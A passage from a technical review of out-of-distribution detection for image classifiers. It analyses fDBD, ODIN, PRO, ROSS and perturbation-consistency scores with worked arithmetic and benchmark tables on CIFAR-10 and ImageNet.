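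The last row is their detector, fDBD, which divides the average boundary distance by the features' distance from the mean of the training features. On its own, the distance from the mean is almost useless, with AUROCs between 42% and 59%. But boundary distance tends to grow with it for both ID and OOD images, so dividing by it makes the comparison fairer. The detector also works better with the average over all boundaries than with the nearest boundary alone, although the nearest one determines the smallest change that would switch the class.

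Liu and Qin support this with a theoretical model. They assume that the ID feature vectors form one round Gaussian cloud per class and that the clouds are arranged symmetrically. They count a feature vector as ID if it lies within two standard deviations of a class mean and as OOD otherwise. In this model, ID feature vectors are on average farther from the decision boundaries than OOD ones at the same distance from the overall mean. But this largely follows from placing the ID feature vectors around the class means. The two-standard-deviation rule is also unrealistic in many dimensions. In a round Gaussian cloud with 512 dimensions, as in a ResNet-18's feature space, a typical point lies about 23 standard deviations from the mean, so nearly all ID images would count as OOD.

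fDBD needs no perturbation, and on CIFAR-10 it takes 0.53 milliseconds per image, as long as plain MSP. A detector can therefore use distance in feature space without touching the image. A perturbation of the pixels can add information about the earlier layers, where a small change to one image may move the features much further than the same change to another. Liu and Qin's distances do not cover that part of the network.

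### Sensitivity near and away from the training images

According to the third explanation, training flattens the network's function around the training images but leaves it uneven elsewhere. Novak, Bahri and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018). They trained a 20-layer fully connected network 128 times and measured its sensitivity along closed loops through the space of possible images. Some loops passed through three training digits of the same class, some through three digits of different classes, and some through random points that resembled no digit.

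Their first measure was the norm of the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every class probability with respect to every pixel value. The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared derivatives. If small Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ perturbs the image, the expected squared change in the probabilities is about σ² times the squared norm. The norm dropped sharply near each digit on the loops through training digits, but stayed roughly constant on the random loops. The network was more sensitive between digits of different classes than between digits of the same class.

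Training coverage could explain this result, but so could the slope of the softmax. The Jacobian is of the probabilities rather than the logits, so it shrinks when predictions are confident and the softmax is nearly flat. The network classified all its training digits correctly, probably with very high confidence. A path from one class to another must cross a decision boundary, where the softmax is steep.

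Novak and colleagues themselves show how strong this effect can be. If all logits have gradients of similar size at every image, the gradient of the true class's probability p has a length of roughly

between 1.05 and 1.41 times √M · p(1 − p)

for ten classes, where M is the average squared length of one logit's gradient. The derivation also ignores any overlap in direction between the logits' gradients. They compared the formula with measurements on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images and found a close match. Much of the variation in sensitivity between those images therefore comes from p(1 − p). Some misclassified images even had Jacobian norms many orders of magnitude smaller than those of correctly classified ones. This is what the softmax slope predicts for confident errors, and an OOD image with a very confident prediction could look equally stable.

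Novak and colleagues' second measure does not use the softmax. Their network used ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. As long as no unit switches between these two states, the logits are a linear function of the pixels. They counted how often units switched along each loop and found fewer switches near training digits than elsewhere. The count depends only on the units inside the network, so confident predictions cannot explain this difference.

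But the number of switches measures how often the slope of the logits can change, and a slope that rarely changes can still be steep. Neither measure therefore shows how far the logits move for ID and OOD images with the same clean score, which is what matters for detection. The experiment also compared training digits with mixtures of digits and random points, not with photographs of unfamiliar objects. Its networks were fully connected, whereas the CIFAR-10 detectors use convolutional ones. The experiment supports training coverage as a general mechanism, but doesn't estimate how large the effect is for the images in OpenOOD.

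### High confidence far from the training data

MSP scores can become more stable, rather than less, as images get further from the training data. Hein and colleagues prove that ReLU networks become almost certain of their predictions when an input is scaled up far enough.

The proof uses the fact that such a network divides the input space into finitely many convex regions and is linear in each. So if all pixel values of an image are multiplied by a growing factor α, the image stays in one region beyond some α. From then on, the gaps between the logits change at a constant rate as α grows. Unless two classes respond identically in that region, one logit's lead over all the others grows without limit in almost every direction, and MSP approaches 1.

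Far from the training data, a small perturbation can change the logits as much as before, because their slopes are constant within the region. But MSP hardly changes, because p(1 − p) approaches zero. A score is therefore not always sensitive to perturbations where training data is lacking.

Pixel values have an upper limit, so the theorem does not apply directly to images. Hein and colleagues tested the idea by scaling up images of uniform random noise until the CIFAR-10 model gave one class a probability of 99.9%, which took a median factor of 8.1. They then forced the pixel values back into the valid range, and the model still gave 99.9% of the images an MSP above 0.95. The model can therefore make very confident predictions on meaningless images even when their pixel values are valid.

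The softmax slope and training coverage can even imply opposite rankings of which images shift more. On their CIFAR-10 model, house numbers had a higher average MSP than CIFAR-100 images, although house numbers look less like the training data. One would usually expect the CIFAR-100 scores to shift more based on confidence alone, but the house numbers to have larger logit changes based on training coverage alone. Comparing the shifts in MSP with the shifts in the logit margin on the same images would help separate the two effects.

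Hein and colleagues also show that training on an image does not automatically make scores stable around it. They trained a second CIFAR-10 model to give noise images equal class probabilities, which lowered the average MSP on noise from 0.825 to 0.100. An attack that could change each pixel value by up to 0.3, about 77 grey levels, still raised the average to 0.985. When they included attacked noise images in training, the average under attack was only 0.112. The attack's limit was over a thousand times the total change that PRO makes with MSP, so the result does not rule out that ordinary training makes scores stable over a much smaller area.

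### What adversarial training guarantees

Chen and colleagues give a mathematical argument for why adversarial training should make ID scores robust. Suppose that, for each ID image, an attacker picks the perturbation within the budget that gives the highest cross-entropy loss. If these highest losses average less than E, then the lowest MSP within the budget averages more than exp(−E):

1. The cross-entropy loss is −log p_y, where p_y is the probability of the true class. By assumption, its highest value within the budget averages less than E.
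2. MSP is the highest of all class probabilities, so it is at least p_y. At every perturbed image, −log MSP is therefore no greater than the loss, and its highest value also averages less than E.
3. The highest value of −log MSP occurs where MSP is lowest. The logarithm of the lowest MSP therefore averages more than −E.
4. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a set of positive numbers is at least the exponential of their average logarithm. The lowest MSP therefore averages more than exp(−E).

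Chen and colleagues assume in their proof that the top class is the true one. The second step shows that this assumption is unnecessary. If the model misclassifies an image, its MSP is higher than the probability of the true class, so the bound still holds.

For example, suppose the attack can lower the probability of the true class to 0.9 for one ID image and 0.4 for another. The losses are 0.105 and 0.916, which average 0.511, and exp(−0.511) is 0.60. The two probabilities average 0.65, and the lowest MSPs cannot average less than that.

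In their supplement, Chen and colleagues extend the bound to the entropy score. For a given top probability p, the entropy score is lowest when the other C − 1 classes share the remaining probability equally. It is then

h(p) = p log p + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(C − 1))

The derivative of h is log(p(C − 1)/(1 − p)), which is zero at p = 1/C and positive above it. A higher MSP therefore means a higher worst possible entropy score. Since h is also convex, Jensen's inequality applies again, and the lowest entropy score within the budget averages at least h(exp(−E)), as long as exp(−E) is at least 1/C. For ten classes, this gives:

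| Bound on the average adversarial loss, E | Lowest MSP averages more than | Largest MSP shift averages less than | Lowest entropy score averages at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | −0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.39 | −1.53 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.63 | −2.05 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.86 | −2.30 |
| 2.303 (log 10) | 0.10 | 0.90 | −2.303 |

The third column follows because the original and perturbed MSP both lie between the lowest MSP and 1, so they can differ by at most 1 minus the lowest MSP. This column is the one relevant to fragility, and the guarantee it gives is weak. Even with an E of 0.5, the average ID score could shift by up to 0.39. To guarantee an average shift below 0.05, E would have to be below about 0.051.

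Once E reaches log C, the bound is trivial, because MSP is never lower than 1/C. Log C is 2.30 for 10 classes, 4.61 for 100 and 6.91 for 1,000. A model that gives every class the same probability has a loss of exactly log C and satisfies the bound without having learned anything.

The bound also applies to an average, so it constrains individual images only weakly. With an E of 0.5, an attack could push the true-class probability to 0.5 or lower on up to 72% of ID images. E is also hard to establish in practice. PGD may miss the worst perturbation, so its estimate of the average loss can be too low. E must also hold for new ID images, on which the adversarial loss may be higher than on the training images.

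Ordinary training computes the loss only on unperturbed images, so the same steps bound the average MSP on those images but not the scores around each one. Chen and colleagues' view that ordinary training also smooths the score around ID images is therefore based on their measurements, not on this proof.

The bound does not cover OOD images, with or without adversarial training. Chen and colleagues reason that training does not push a model to be robust on images it never sees, but that does not make the model's scores on those images fragile. Two models could behave identically on ID images and differently on OOD images. The first might give all ten classes the same probability around every OOD image, so its MSP would stay at 0.1 under any small perturbation. The second might change its prediction at the slightest perturbation. Both would satisfy the same bound, but only the second would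 have OOD scores that move more than its ID scores.

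## ODIN: perturbations that raise confidence

Eight years before PRO, Liang and colleagues reported what looks like the opposite result. Their detector, ODIN (Out-of-DIstribution detector for Neural networks), perturbs each image to raise the classifier's confidence. It relies on ID scores rising more than OOD scores, which would make ID scores more sensitive. A difference in softmax temperature explains part of the conflict, because ODIN usually divides the logits by 1,000 while plain MSP does not scale them.

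### The procedure

Liang and colleagues presented ODIN at the ICLR conference in 2018. It needs no retraining and scores an image in three steps:

1. Divide all logits by a temperature T and compute the MSP, S(x; T).
2. Compute the gradient of log S with respect to the pixel values, and move every value by ε in the direction that raises the score.
3. Run the changed image through the network, compute its temperature-scaled MSP and compare that with the threshold.

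The logarithm does not change the perturbation, because log S increases with S and their gradients therefore have the same signs. Unlike PRO, ODIN takes a single step and always uses the score after the step.

Liang and colleagues tried ten values of T between 1 and 1,000, and 21 values of ε between 0 and 0.004. On CIFAR-10, they usually chose a T of 1,000 and an ε between 0.0004 and 0.0016. A step of 0.0014 changes each pixel by at most 0.36 of a grey level. They tuned both settings on 1,000 held-out images from each OOD test set, so the detector had a separate ε for each kind of OOD image. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) later changed the search so that it needs no OOD images.

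### The original results

The best-known result comes from a DenseNet, a convolutional network with 100 layers, trained on CIFAR-10. On patches cropped from Tiny ImageNet photographs, ODIN lowered FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3% and raised AUROC from 95.3% to 99.1%. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, ODIN lowered FPR95 on the same patches from 67.8% to 17.3% and raised AUROC from 83.0% to 97.1%. These FPR95 figures use the ordinary definition, so they are not comparable with the OpenOOD figures.

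Most of the improvement on CIFAR-10 came from the temperature. Liang and colleagues also tuned ODIN on one OOD set and tested it on the others. For cropped images from LSUN, a collection of scene photographs, the best setting was T = 1,000 with no perturbation at all. The results with that setting therefore very likely show what temperature achieves alone:

| OOD test set | FPR95, MSP | FPR95, T = 1,000, no perturbation | FPR95, T = 1,000, ε = 0.0014 |
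|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 34.7 | 6.6 | 4.3 |
| Tiny ImageNet, resized | 40.7 | 14.9 | 7.5 |
| LSUN, cropped | 39.3 | 8.1 | 13.8 |
| LSUN, resized | 33.6 | 10.4 | 4.8 |
| iSUN (scenes), resized | 37.2 | 12.6 | 6.3 |

On average, temperature scaling lowers FPR95 from 37.1% to 10.5%, and adding the perturbation lowers it to 7.3%, though the perturbation makes detection worse on cropped LSUN images. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) also concludes that temperature scaling generally helps more than the perturbation.

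Temperature can change the order of the scores. At T = 1, MSP depends heavily on the gap between the top logit and the runner-up, but at a high temperature it depends almost entirely on the average gap between the top logit and all the others. Liang and colleagues found that, at the same average gap, ID images tend to have more uneven gaps than OOD images. They give the example of a dog photograph, whose "dog" logit is close to "cat" but far above "truck". Suppose a four-class network gives an ID image gaps of 1, 8 and 9, and an OOD image three gaps of 6, so that both average 6. At T = 1, the ID image has an MSP of 0.73 and the OOD image 0.99. At T = 1,000, their scores are almost equal, so the high temperature removes the ID image's disadvantage.

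Near-OOD images gave much smaller gains. With CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, the AUROC of the CIFAR-10 DenseNet rose only from 89.0% to 89.8%. With the datasets swapped, AUROC rose from 76.1% to 76.7%.

### The gradient argument

For a small step, log S rises by about ε · Σᵢ |∂ log S/∂xᵢ|, so it rises more for images where this sum is larger. Liang and colleagues plotted the sum for their CIFAR-10 DenseNet at T = 1,000 and found that it tended to be larger for ID images than for images from most of the OOD sets.

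They also compared ID and OOD images with the same clean score, a comparison that matters more for a detector. The score again tended to be steeper around the ID images.

### Results on the OpenOOD models

Chen and colleagues tested ODIN on OpenOOD's default classifiers and found that it often performs worse than plain MSP. The table gives FPR95 and AUROC in percent. The table includes the energy score because that score uses no perturbation and, like MSP at a high temperature, does not level off for confident predictions.

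| Classifier and OOD images | MSP | Energy score | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near | 48.18 / 88.03 | 61.34 / 87.58 | 76.19 / 82.87 |
| CIFAR-10, far | 31.72 / 90.73 | 41.70 / 91.21 | 57.62 / 87.96 |
| CIFAR-100, near | 54.80 / 80.27 | 55.62 / 80.91 | 57.91 / 79.90 |
| CIFAR-100, far | 58.70 / 77.76 | 56.59 / 79.77 | 58.86 / 79.28 |
| ImageNet, near | 65.68 / 76.02 | 68.56 / 75.89 | 72.50 / 74.75 |
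| ImageNet, far | 51.45 / 85.23 | 38.39 / 89.47 | 43.96 / 89.47 |

Averaged over the six OOD sets for the CIFAR-10 model, ODIN does worse than MSP, with an FPR95 of 63.81% against 37.21% and an AUROC of 86.26% against 89.83%. The gap is larger on average for near-OOD sets, but the largest is on house numbers, a far-OOD set, where FPR95 rises from 25.82% with MSP to 68.61% with ODIN. But on MNIST, ODIN's AUROC of 95.24% is the highest of the detectors that Chen and colleagues tested on this model.

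On ImageNet, ODIN worsens near-OOD detection but improves far-OOD detection. The energy score reaches the same far-OOD AUROC without a perturbation, so the improvement may come from ODIN's temperature scaling alone. Chen and colleagues write in their supplement that ODIN reduces far-OOD performance on all their ImageNet models, but their results for the default model show an improvement.

The benchmark's settings may also put ODIN at a disadvantage. *Image based Outlier Synthesis* (Regmi, 2026) reports that OpenOOD specifies only two values for ε, 0.0014 and 0.0028. OpenOOD's search therefore cannot turn the perturbation off, whereas the original search set ε to 0 for cropped LSUN images on all three CIFAR-10 networks.

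### The same logit change at two temperatures

At T = 1,000, MSP is almost linear in the logits, so it no longer levels off for confident predictions as it does at T = 1.

Take the two predictions introduced at the start, and let the confident one (a logit of 10 and nine of 2) belong to an ID image and the unsure one (4, 3 and eight of 1) to an OOD image. Suppose a perturbation raises only the top logit:

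| Rise in top logit | Temperature | Change in ID score | Change in OOD score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for both images | 1 | 0.9970 → 0.9989 (+0.0019) | 0.566 → 0.780 (+0.214) |
| 1 for both images | 1,000 | 0.10072 → 0.10081 (+0.00009) | 0.10025 → 0.10034 (+0.00009) |
| 2 for ID, 1 for OOD | 1 | 0.9970 → 0.9996 (+0.0026) | 0.566 → 0.780 (+0.214) |
| 2 for ID, 1 for OOD | 1,000 | 0.10072 → 0.10090 (+0.00018) | 0.10025 → 0.10034 (+0.00009) |

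When a perturbation raises the ID and OOD logits equally, the OOD score moves over 110 times as far as the ID score at T = 1, but the two scores move equally at T = 1,000. When it raises the ID logit twice as much as the OOD logit, the OOD score still moves about 80 times as far at T = 1, but the ID score moves more at T = 1,000. For the same network and perturbation, which score moves more can therefore depend on the temperature T.

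The argument so far is arithmetic and holds for any classifier, but whether ID logits move further has to be measured. Liang and colleagues' gradients at T = 1,000 are close to a direct measurement of the logits, and they suggest that ID logits move further on the DenseNet. Chen and colleagues measured score shifts with plain MSP on other networks. Neither paper compares the average shifts at both temperatures on the same network.

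### What temperature does not explain

Liang and colleagues report that, at T = 1, the score is also steeper around ID images than around OOD images with the same clean score, a difference that must come from the logits. This finding contradicts the training-coverage explanation, under which OOD logits should move further. It also conflicts with PRO's gains on near-OOD images. If the score were steeper around ID images than around OOD images with equal scores, perturbing both to lower their scores would make detection worse.

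If a small perturbation raises an image's score, reversing it lowers the score by about the same amount. For a given network, OOD set and temperature, small perturbations can therefore improve AUROC either by raising scores or by lowering them, but not both. Raising scores helps if ID scores change more than OOD scores of similar value, and lowering them helps if OOD scores change more. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* describes ODIN and PRO as two ways of exploiting the instability of OOD scores, but ODIN raises scores, so by this argument such instability would make it worse.

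Chen and colleagues' results for the default CIFAR-10 model fit this pattern. The table compares AUROC after lowering the score (PRO with temperature-scaled MSP, for which they list T = 1,000) and after raising it (ODIN). They do not report an unperturbed score at high temperature, so the energy score again stands in for it.

| OOD test set | Score lowered (PRO) | Energy score | Score raised (ODIN) |
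|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 88.94 | 86.36 | 82.18 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 91.31 | 88.80 | 83.55 |
| MNIST | 93.41 | 94.32 | 95.24 |
| SVHN | 93.96 | 91.79 | 84.58 |
| Textures | 90.02 | 89.47 | 86.94 |
| Places365 | 91.22 | 89.25 | 85.07 |

Lowering the score works better than raising it on five sets, while raising it works better on MNIST. The energy score falls in between every time. The comparison is rough, because the energy score differs from temperature-scaled MSP, and Chen and colleagues don't list the temperature they used for ODIN. But the contrast between MNIST and house numbers recurs across their ten CIFAR models, eight of which had robust training. Compared with plain MSP, ODIN improves AUROC on MNIST for all ten models and worsens it on house numbers for nine. PRO with MSP worsens AUROC on MNIST and improves it on house numbers for all ten. This suggests that scores are steeper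 for house numbers, and flatter for MNIST digits, than for similarly confident ID images. Whether OOD scores move more than ID scores may therefore depend on the OOD set.

Chen and colleagues attribute ODIN's poor near-OOD results to its raising false confidence on near-OOD images while leaving the high confidence on ID images unchanged. They argue that PRO instead lowers the scores of near-OOD images with falsely high confidence. The ceiling on MSP makes their explanation of ODIN plausible at T = 1, but the ceiling alone cannot make detection worse, because equal logit changes do not change the order of the scores. ODIN can lower AUROC only if the logits of some OOD images rise more than those of ID images with slightly higher scores.

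Raising confidence can improve detection on near-OOD images too. Liang and colleagues trained three networks on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes and used the other 20 as OOD images. The best temperature was 1 for all three, so the perturbation alone produced the gain over MSP, which was 1.2 or 1.3 points of AUROC. The best ε was between 0.00005 and 0.0002, and OpenOOD's smallest value is 7 to 28 times as large. Step length could therefore explain part of the disagreement, as could differences between the networks and the OOD images.

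To separate these causes, researchers would have to raise and lower the scores of the same images on one network, at both temperatures and with several step lengths. They would also have to record how the logits change and compare ID and OOD images with equal clean scores. If the OOD logits moved further on OpenOOD's ResNet-18 and the ID logits moved further on the DenseNet, both papers would be right about their own models, because the direction of the effect would depend on the network.

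## Random noise: the ROSS measurements of score instability

PRO and ODIN both perturb an image along a gradient, so their results depend on whether they lower or raise the score. Random noise is not chosen to do either. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, which Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in June 2026, describes a noise-based detector called ROSS. They designed it mainly to withstand attacks, but they also measured how much scores vary when noise is added to unattacked images.

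### The median and the MAD

ROSS makes 25 copies of an image and adds fresh Gaussian noise to each, with a standard deviation σ of 0.1. It then computes an ordinary detection score for every copy and takes the median of the 25 scores. To measure instability, it uses the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the scores from their median.

Suppose five noisy copies have MSPs of 0.93, 0.40, 0.96, 0.90 and 0.95. The median is 0.93. The distances from it are 0, 0.53, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.02, and the median of these distances, the MAD, is 0.03. The standard deviation is 0.21, almost entirely because of the one copy at 0.40.

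The MAD therefore describes typical variation and does not reflect rare collapses, whereas the claim by Chen and colleagues concerns the largest shift within a perturbation budget. It also compares the noisy copies with each other, not with the original image. If noise lowered every copy's MSP from 0.95 to about 0.60, the MAD would be close to zero. A higher MAD for OOD images is only indirect evidence for the claim.

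With only 25 copies, the MAD is also a rough estimate. If the noisy scores were normally distributed, its typical error would be about 23% of its true value, compared with 14% for the standard deviation. This error alone makes ID and OOD images somewhat harder to tell apart.

Stoica and colleagues illustrate the idea with one CIFAR-10 image and one Tiny ImageNet image. The GEN scores of the images' noisy copies have similar medians, so the median alone could not separate the two images, but the Tiny ImageNet scores vary much more. The researchers show only this pair and don't report how often such pairs occur.

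### How well instability alone separates the images

The main ROSS test on CIFAR-10 uses GEN with OpenOOD's default ResNet-18, and the results are averaged over three training runs. The table gives the AUROC, in percent, of the median and of the MAD, where a low MAD counts as a sign of an ID image. The GEN scores for unperturbed images come from Chen and colleagues, who tested the same default model.

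| OOD test set | GEN without noise | Median of noisy GEN scores | MAD alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (near) | 87.21 | 82.95 | 72.68 |
| Tiny ImageNet (near) | 89.20 | 85.59 | 73.29 |
| MNIST (far) | 93.83 | 84.47 | 64.69 |
| SVHN (far) | 91.97 | 76.30 | 78.22 |
| Textures (far) | 90.14 | 84.66 | 61.08 |
| Places365 (far) | 89.46 | 88.38 | 72.73 |
| Average of six | 90.30 | 83.73 | 70.45 |

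The MAD separates OOD from in-distribution images better than chance on all six sets. Because AUROC depends on how images rank, a few OOD images with very large variation could not produce this result. On the CIFAR-10 model, OOD scores tend to be less stable under noise than in-distribution scores.

House numbers have the highest MAD, and MNIST digits have one of the lowest. PRO and ODIN showed the same contrast with perturbations that follow a gradient. Since it also appears with random noise, the contrast doesn't depend on following a gradient.

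The median still separates ID from OOD images better than instability does on every set except house numbers, and GEN without noise does better than both on all six. These figures also compare images at all levels of confidence, so they don't show that OOD scores are less stable than ID scores of the same size.

### Far-OOD images with stable scores

The MAD does worst on Textures, with an AUROC of 61.08% and an FPR95 of 84.19%. Stoica and colleagues suggest that the network gives some far-OOD images a low score that noise hardly changes. They don't report the medians and MADs of individual texture images, which would test this hypothesis.

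The formula for GEN offers a simpler explanation for at least part of the problem. GEN reaches its lowest value when all classes are equally likely, and near that point it is almost flat. For confident predictions, by contrast, it reacts strongly to small changes in tiny probabilities. The table shows how far MSP and GEN (γ = 0.1, all ten classes) fall when the top logit drops by 1:

| Logits before the change | Fall in MSP | Fall in GEN |
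|---|---|---|
| 10 and nine of 2 (confident) | 0.005 | 0.48 |
| 4, 3 and eight of 1 (unsure) | 0.242 | 0.26 |
| 1 and nine of 0 (nearly equal) | 0.132 | 0.04 |

The GEN score changes least for the prediction with nearly equal class probabilities and most for the confident one. A texture image with nearly equal probabilities could therefore look very stable under GEN even if noise changed its logits as much as those of an ID image. With MSP, the confident prediction looks by far the most stable.

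The MSP results support this explanation. In the supplement, the MAD of MSP reaches an AUROC of 80.04% on Textures, 80.29% on MNIST and 82.28% on average. MSP and GEN use the same class probabilities, so differences in their formulas can account for much of the gap in AUROC. Confident predictions get a low MAD from the softmax slope alone, so the higher MSP figures are not better evidence of instability in the network.

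For each unit that the top logit's lead grows, GEN becomes only about 10% less sensitive to changes in that lead, compared with about 63% for MSP. GEN's formula therefore does much less to stabilize the scores of confident ID images, yet OOD scores still vary more. This suggests that noise often changes OOD logits more than ID logits, but Stoica and colleagues did not measure the logits.

### Dividing the median by the MAD

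With GEN, dividing the median by the MAD gets an average AUROC of only 39.02%, which is worse than guessing. This ratio is an obvious way to combine the two numbers because it is high for images with both a high score and little variation.

The most likely reason is that GEN scores are negative. Dividing a negative score by a small MAD makes it more negative, so the ratio gives stable images lower scores. For example, an ID image with a median of −4.6 and a MAD of 0.2 gets −23, while an OOD image with a median of −4.5 and a MAD of 1.0 gets −4.5.

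Stoica and colleagues instead attribute the ratio's low AUROCs to the MAD, which they consider unreliable on sets such as house numbers. But the MAD works best on house numbers (78.22%), where the ratio works worst (25.86%). The ratio has its highest AUROC, 49.73%, on Textures, where the MAD works worst. A sign error would produce this pattern. The ratio also stays above chance for MSP, the energy score and fDBD, which are normally positive, and on a CIFAR-100 model where the OOD images had more stable GEN scores than the in-distribution images.

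Positive scores cause a different problem, which Stoica and colleagues designed ROSS to avoid. Suppose an ID image has a median MSP of 0.98 and a MAD of 0.01, and a far-OOD image has a median of 0.15 and a MAD of 0.001. The ratios of median to MAD are 98 and 150, so the far-OOD image has the higher ratio because the network's confidence in it is consistently low.

### How ROSS limits the reward for stability

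ROSS rewards stability only if the median score is already high enough. The cut-off, S₉₅, is the value that 95% of held-out ID images exceed. The final score is

ROSS = min(S₉₅, median) + max(0, median − S₉₅) × (1 + λ/MAD)

where λ sets the size of the reward and is 0.05 in the main experiments. Below the cut-off, the formula returns the median. Above it, the part of the median that exceeds the cut-off grows by a factor of 1 + λ/MAD. This part is never negative, so the formula also removes the sign problem.

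With an invented cut-off of −6, three images might get these scores:

| Image | Median GEN | MAD | Median ÷ MAD | ROSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID | −4.6 | 0.2 | −23 | −4.25 |
| Unstable near-OOD | −4.5 | 1.0 | −4.5 | −4.43 |
| Stable far-OOD | −7.6 | 0.05 | −152 | −7.60 |

The median ranks the near-OOD image slightly above the ID image, but ROSS reverses their order. The far-OOD image ranks last under both, despite its low MAD.

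On CIFAR-10 with GEN, ROSS reaches an average AUROC of 84.72%, compared with 39.02% for the ratio. The fairer comparison is with the median alone, which reaches 83.73%. ROSS equals the median when λ is zero, so the additional 0.99 points must come from the MAD. When Stoica and colleagues increased λ from 0.005 to 0.1, the average AUROC rose from 83.97% to 84.79% and the average FPR95 fell from 51.68% to 45.02%. They write that 0.01 or 0.02 gives the best average on CIFAR-10, but the best averages in their table are at 0.1.

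The FPR95 figures must follow OpenOOD's reversed definition, which places the threshold among the highest-scoring OOD images. Under the ordinary definition, the threshold accepts 95% of ID images and so lies almost exactly at S₉₅. Whatever the value of λ, an image scores above S₉₅ under ROSS only if its median is above S₉₅. The share of OOD images accepted could then hardly change, yet the reported FPR95 falls by almost seven points.

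At a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, ROSS accepts almost the same images as the median without a reward for stability. The MAD helps only at stricter thresholds, which also reject more ID images.

The gain in AUROC depends on the underlying score too. The table gives averages over the six OOD sets:

| Underlying score | Without noise | Median | MAD alone | Median ÷ MAD | ROSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
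| MSP | 89.83 | 84.25 | 82.28 | 83.26 | 84.19 |
| GEN | 90.30 | 83.73 | 70.45 | 39.02 | 84.72 |
| Energy score | 90.00 | 87.49 | 83.06 | 74.58 | 84.42 |
| fDBD | – | 86.79 | 75.60 | 80.75 | 86.64 |

ROSS beats the median only with GEN. They are nearly equal with MSP and fDBD, and ROSS is 3.1 points worse with the energy score. But ROSS has a better FPR95 with MSP, GEN and the energy score, so its benefit is again mostly among the highest-scoring OOD images.

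For the energy score on Textures, the median has an AUROC of 88.30% and the MAD 84.16%, but their ratio has only 65.39%. If two positive quantities each separate the images well, their ratio should rarely separate them this badly, so one of these rows may contain an error.

### What the noise costs

For MSP, GEN and the energy score, every noise-based result in the table is worse than the corresponding score without noise. With GEN, adding noise and taking the median lowers AUROC by 6.6 points, and ROSS recovers only about one of those points. The drop averages 3.9 points on near-OOD images and 7.9 on far-OOD images. It is largest for house numbers, at 15.7 points, and only 1.1 points for scenes from Places365.

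The strength of this noise depends on the scale of the pixel values. Stoica and colleagues set σ to 0.1 but do not state whether they add the noise before or after normalising the image. If they add it before, to pixel values from 0 to 1, the standard deviation is about 25 grey levels, which is plainly visible. If they add it after, the standard deviation is about 6 grey levels.

The second reading seems more likely, because the ROSS experiments follow OpenOOD. In the example code on OpenOOD's *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, the evaluator takes the image preprocessing and the detector as separate settings, so a detector added to that system would normally receive images already normalised. This evidence is indirect, since ROSS could handle preprocessing differently.

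On that reading, the noise moves the image about 20 times as far as PRO's five steps with GEN, but mostly in directions that hardly affect the score. If the score were linear and equally sensitive to every pixel value, the noise would typically change it by only about a third as much as PRO does. The large loss of accuracy therefore suggests that the noise moves images far enough for the score's slope to change, so the slope at the original image doesn't fully explain the loss.

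Less noise costs much less. Stoica and colleagues tested ROSS with GEN at four levels on unattacked images:

| Noise level σ | Grey levels if normalised | Grey levels on the 0–1 scale | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 1.6 | 6.4 | 32.19 | 91.15 |
| 0.05 | 3.2 | 12.8 | 36.07 | 89.55 |
| 0.1 | 6.4 | 25.5 | 45.77 | 84.72 |
| 0.25 | 15.9 | 63.8 | 82.11 | 58.84 |

The ROSS paper uses a noise level of 0.1 because more noise makes ROSS harder to attack, and it describes the loss in performance on unattacked images as minimal. But AUROC falls by 6.4 points when the noise level rises from 0.025 to 0.1.

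The number of copies seems to matter less, although Stoica and colleagues tested it only on attacked images. AUROC varied by less than two points between 5 and 100 copies in every attack setting. Processing 25 copies took 11.43 milliseconds per image on their graphics card, compared with 9.6 for plain MSP. The difference is small because the card handles the copies in parallel. A system whose hardware is already busy would have to do about 25 times as much work.

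At the lowest noise level, ROSS improves on GEN without noise by 0.85 points of AUROC and 8.9 points of FPR95. PRO with GEN does slightly better, with an AUROC of 91.79 and an FPR95 of 29.60, and it uses no random draws. The gain at low noise is the most promising result for ROSS on ordinary images, but its cause is unclear because Stoica and colleagues report only the combined ROSS score at this level. The improvement could come from the MAD or from taking the median of slightly noisy scores.

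## Whether instability says more than confidence already does

PRO and ROSS both rely on OOD scores being less stable than ID scores. But OOD images also tend to get less confident predictions, and the softmax slope alone makes the scores of such predictions less stable. Kalita and Singh asked when stability provides information beyond the output for the unperturbed image. They mainly studied classification errors on ID images, but their theory also applies to OOD detection, and they ran some OOD tests.

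### Six operators and a consistency score

Kalita and Singh make six copies of each image and change each copy slightly with a different operator. The last column shows how often each operator changed the predicted class of CIFAR-10 images, averaged over four convolutional networks.

| Operator | Setting | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 2 degrees | 9.8% |
| Brightness | 10% higher | 2.8% |
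| Contrast | 10% higher | 2.5% |
| Gaussian noise | σ = 0.01 on the 0–1 scale, about 2.6 grey levels | 6.1% |
| Blur | 3 × 3 pixels | 9.1% |
| JPEG compression | quality 75 | 21.7% |

They compute three numbers from the copies. Label stability is the share of copies that keep the original predicted class. Confidence deviation is the average absolute change in MSP. The consistency score combines them with equal weight:

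consistency = ½ · label stability + ½ · (1 − confidence deviation)

Suppose an image has an MSP of 0.90. Five of its six perturbed copies keep its class, with MSPs of 0.92, 0.91, 0.88, 0.85 and 0.80, and the JPEG copy switches to another class with an MSP of 0.60. Label stability is 5/6, or 0.833, and confidence deviation is 0.083, so the consistency score is 0.875.

A high consistency score does not imply a confident prediction. When Kalita and Singh trained the last layer of one network for only 50 steps, the network's average MSP was 0.255, but its average consistency was 0.945, almost the same as the fully trained version's 0.955. The same problem arises for ROSS when far-OOD images get stable but low scores.

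### When a label can flip

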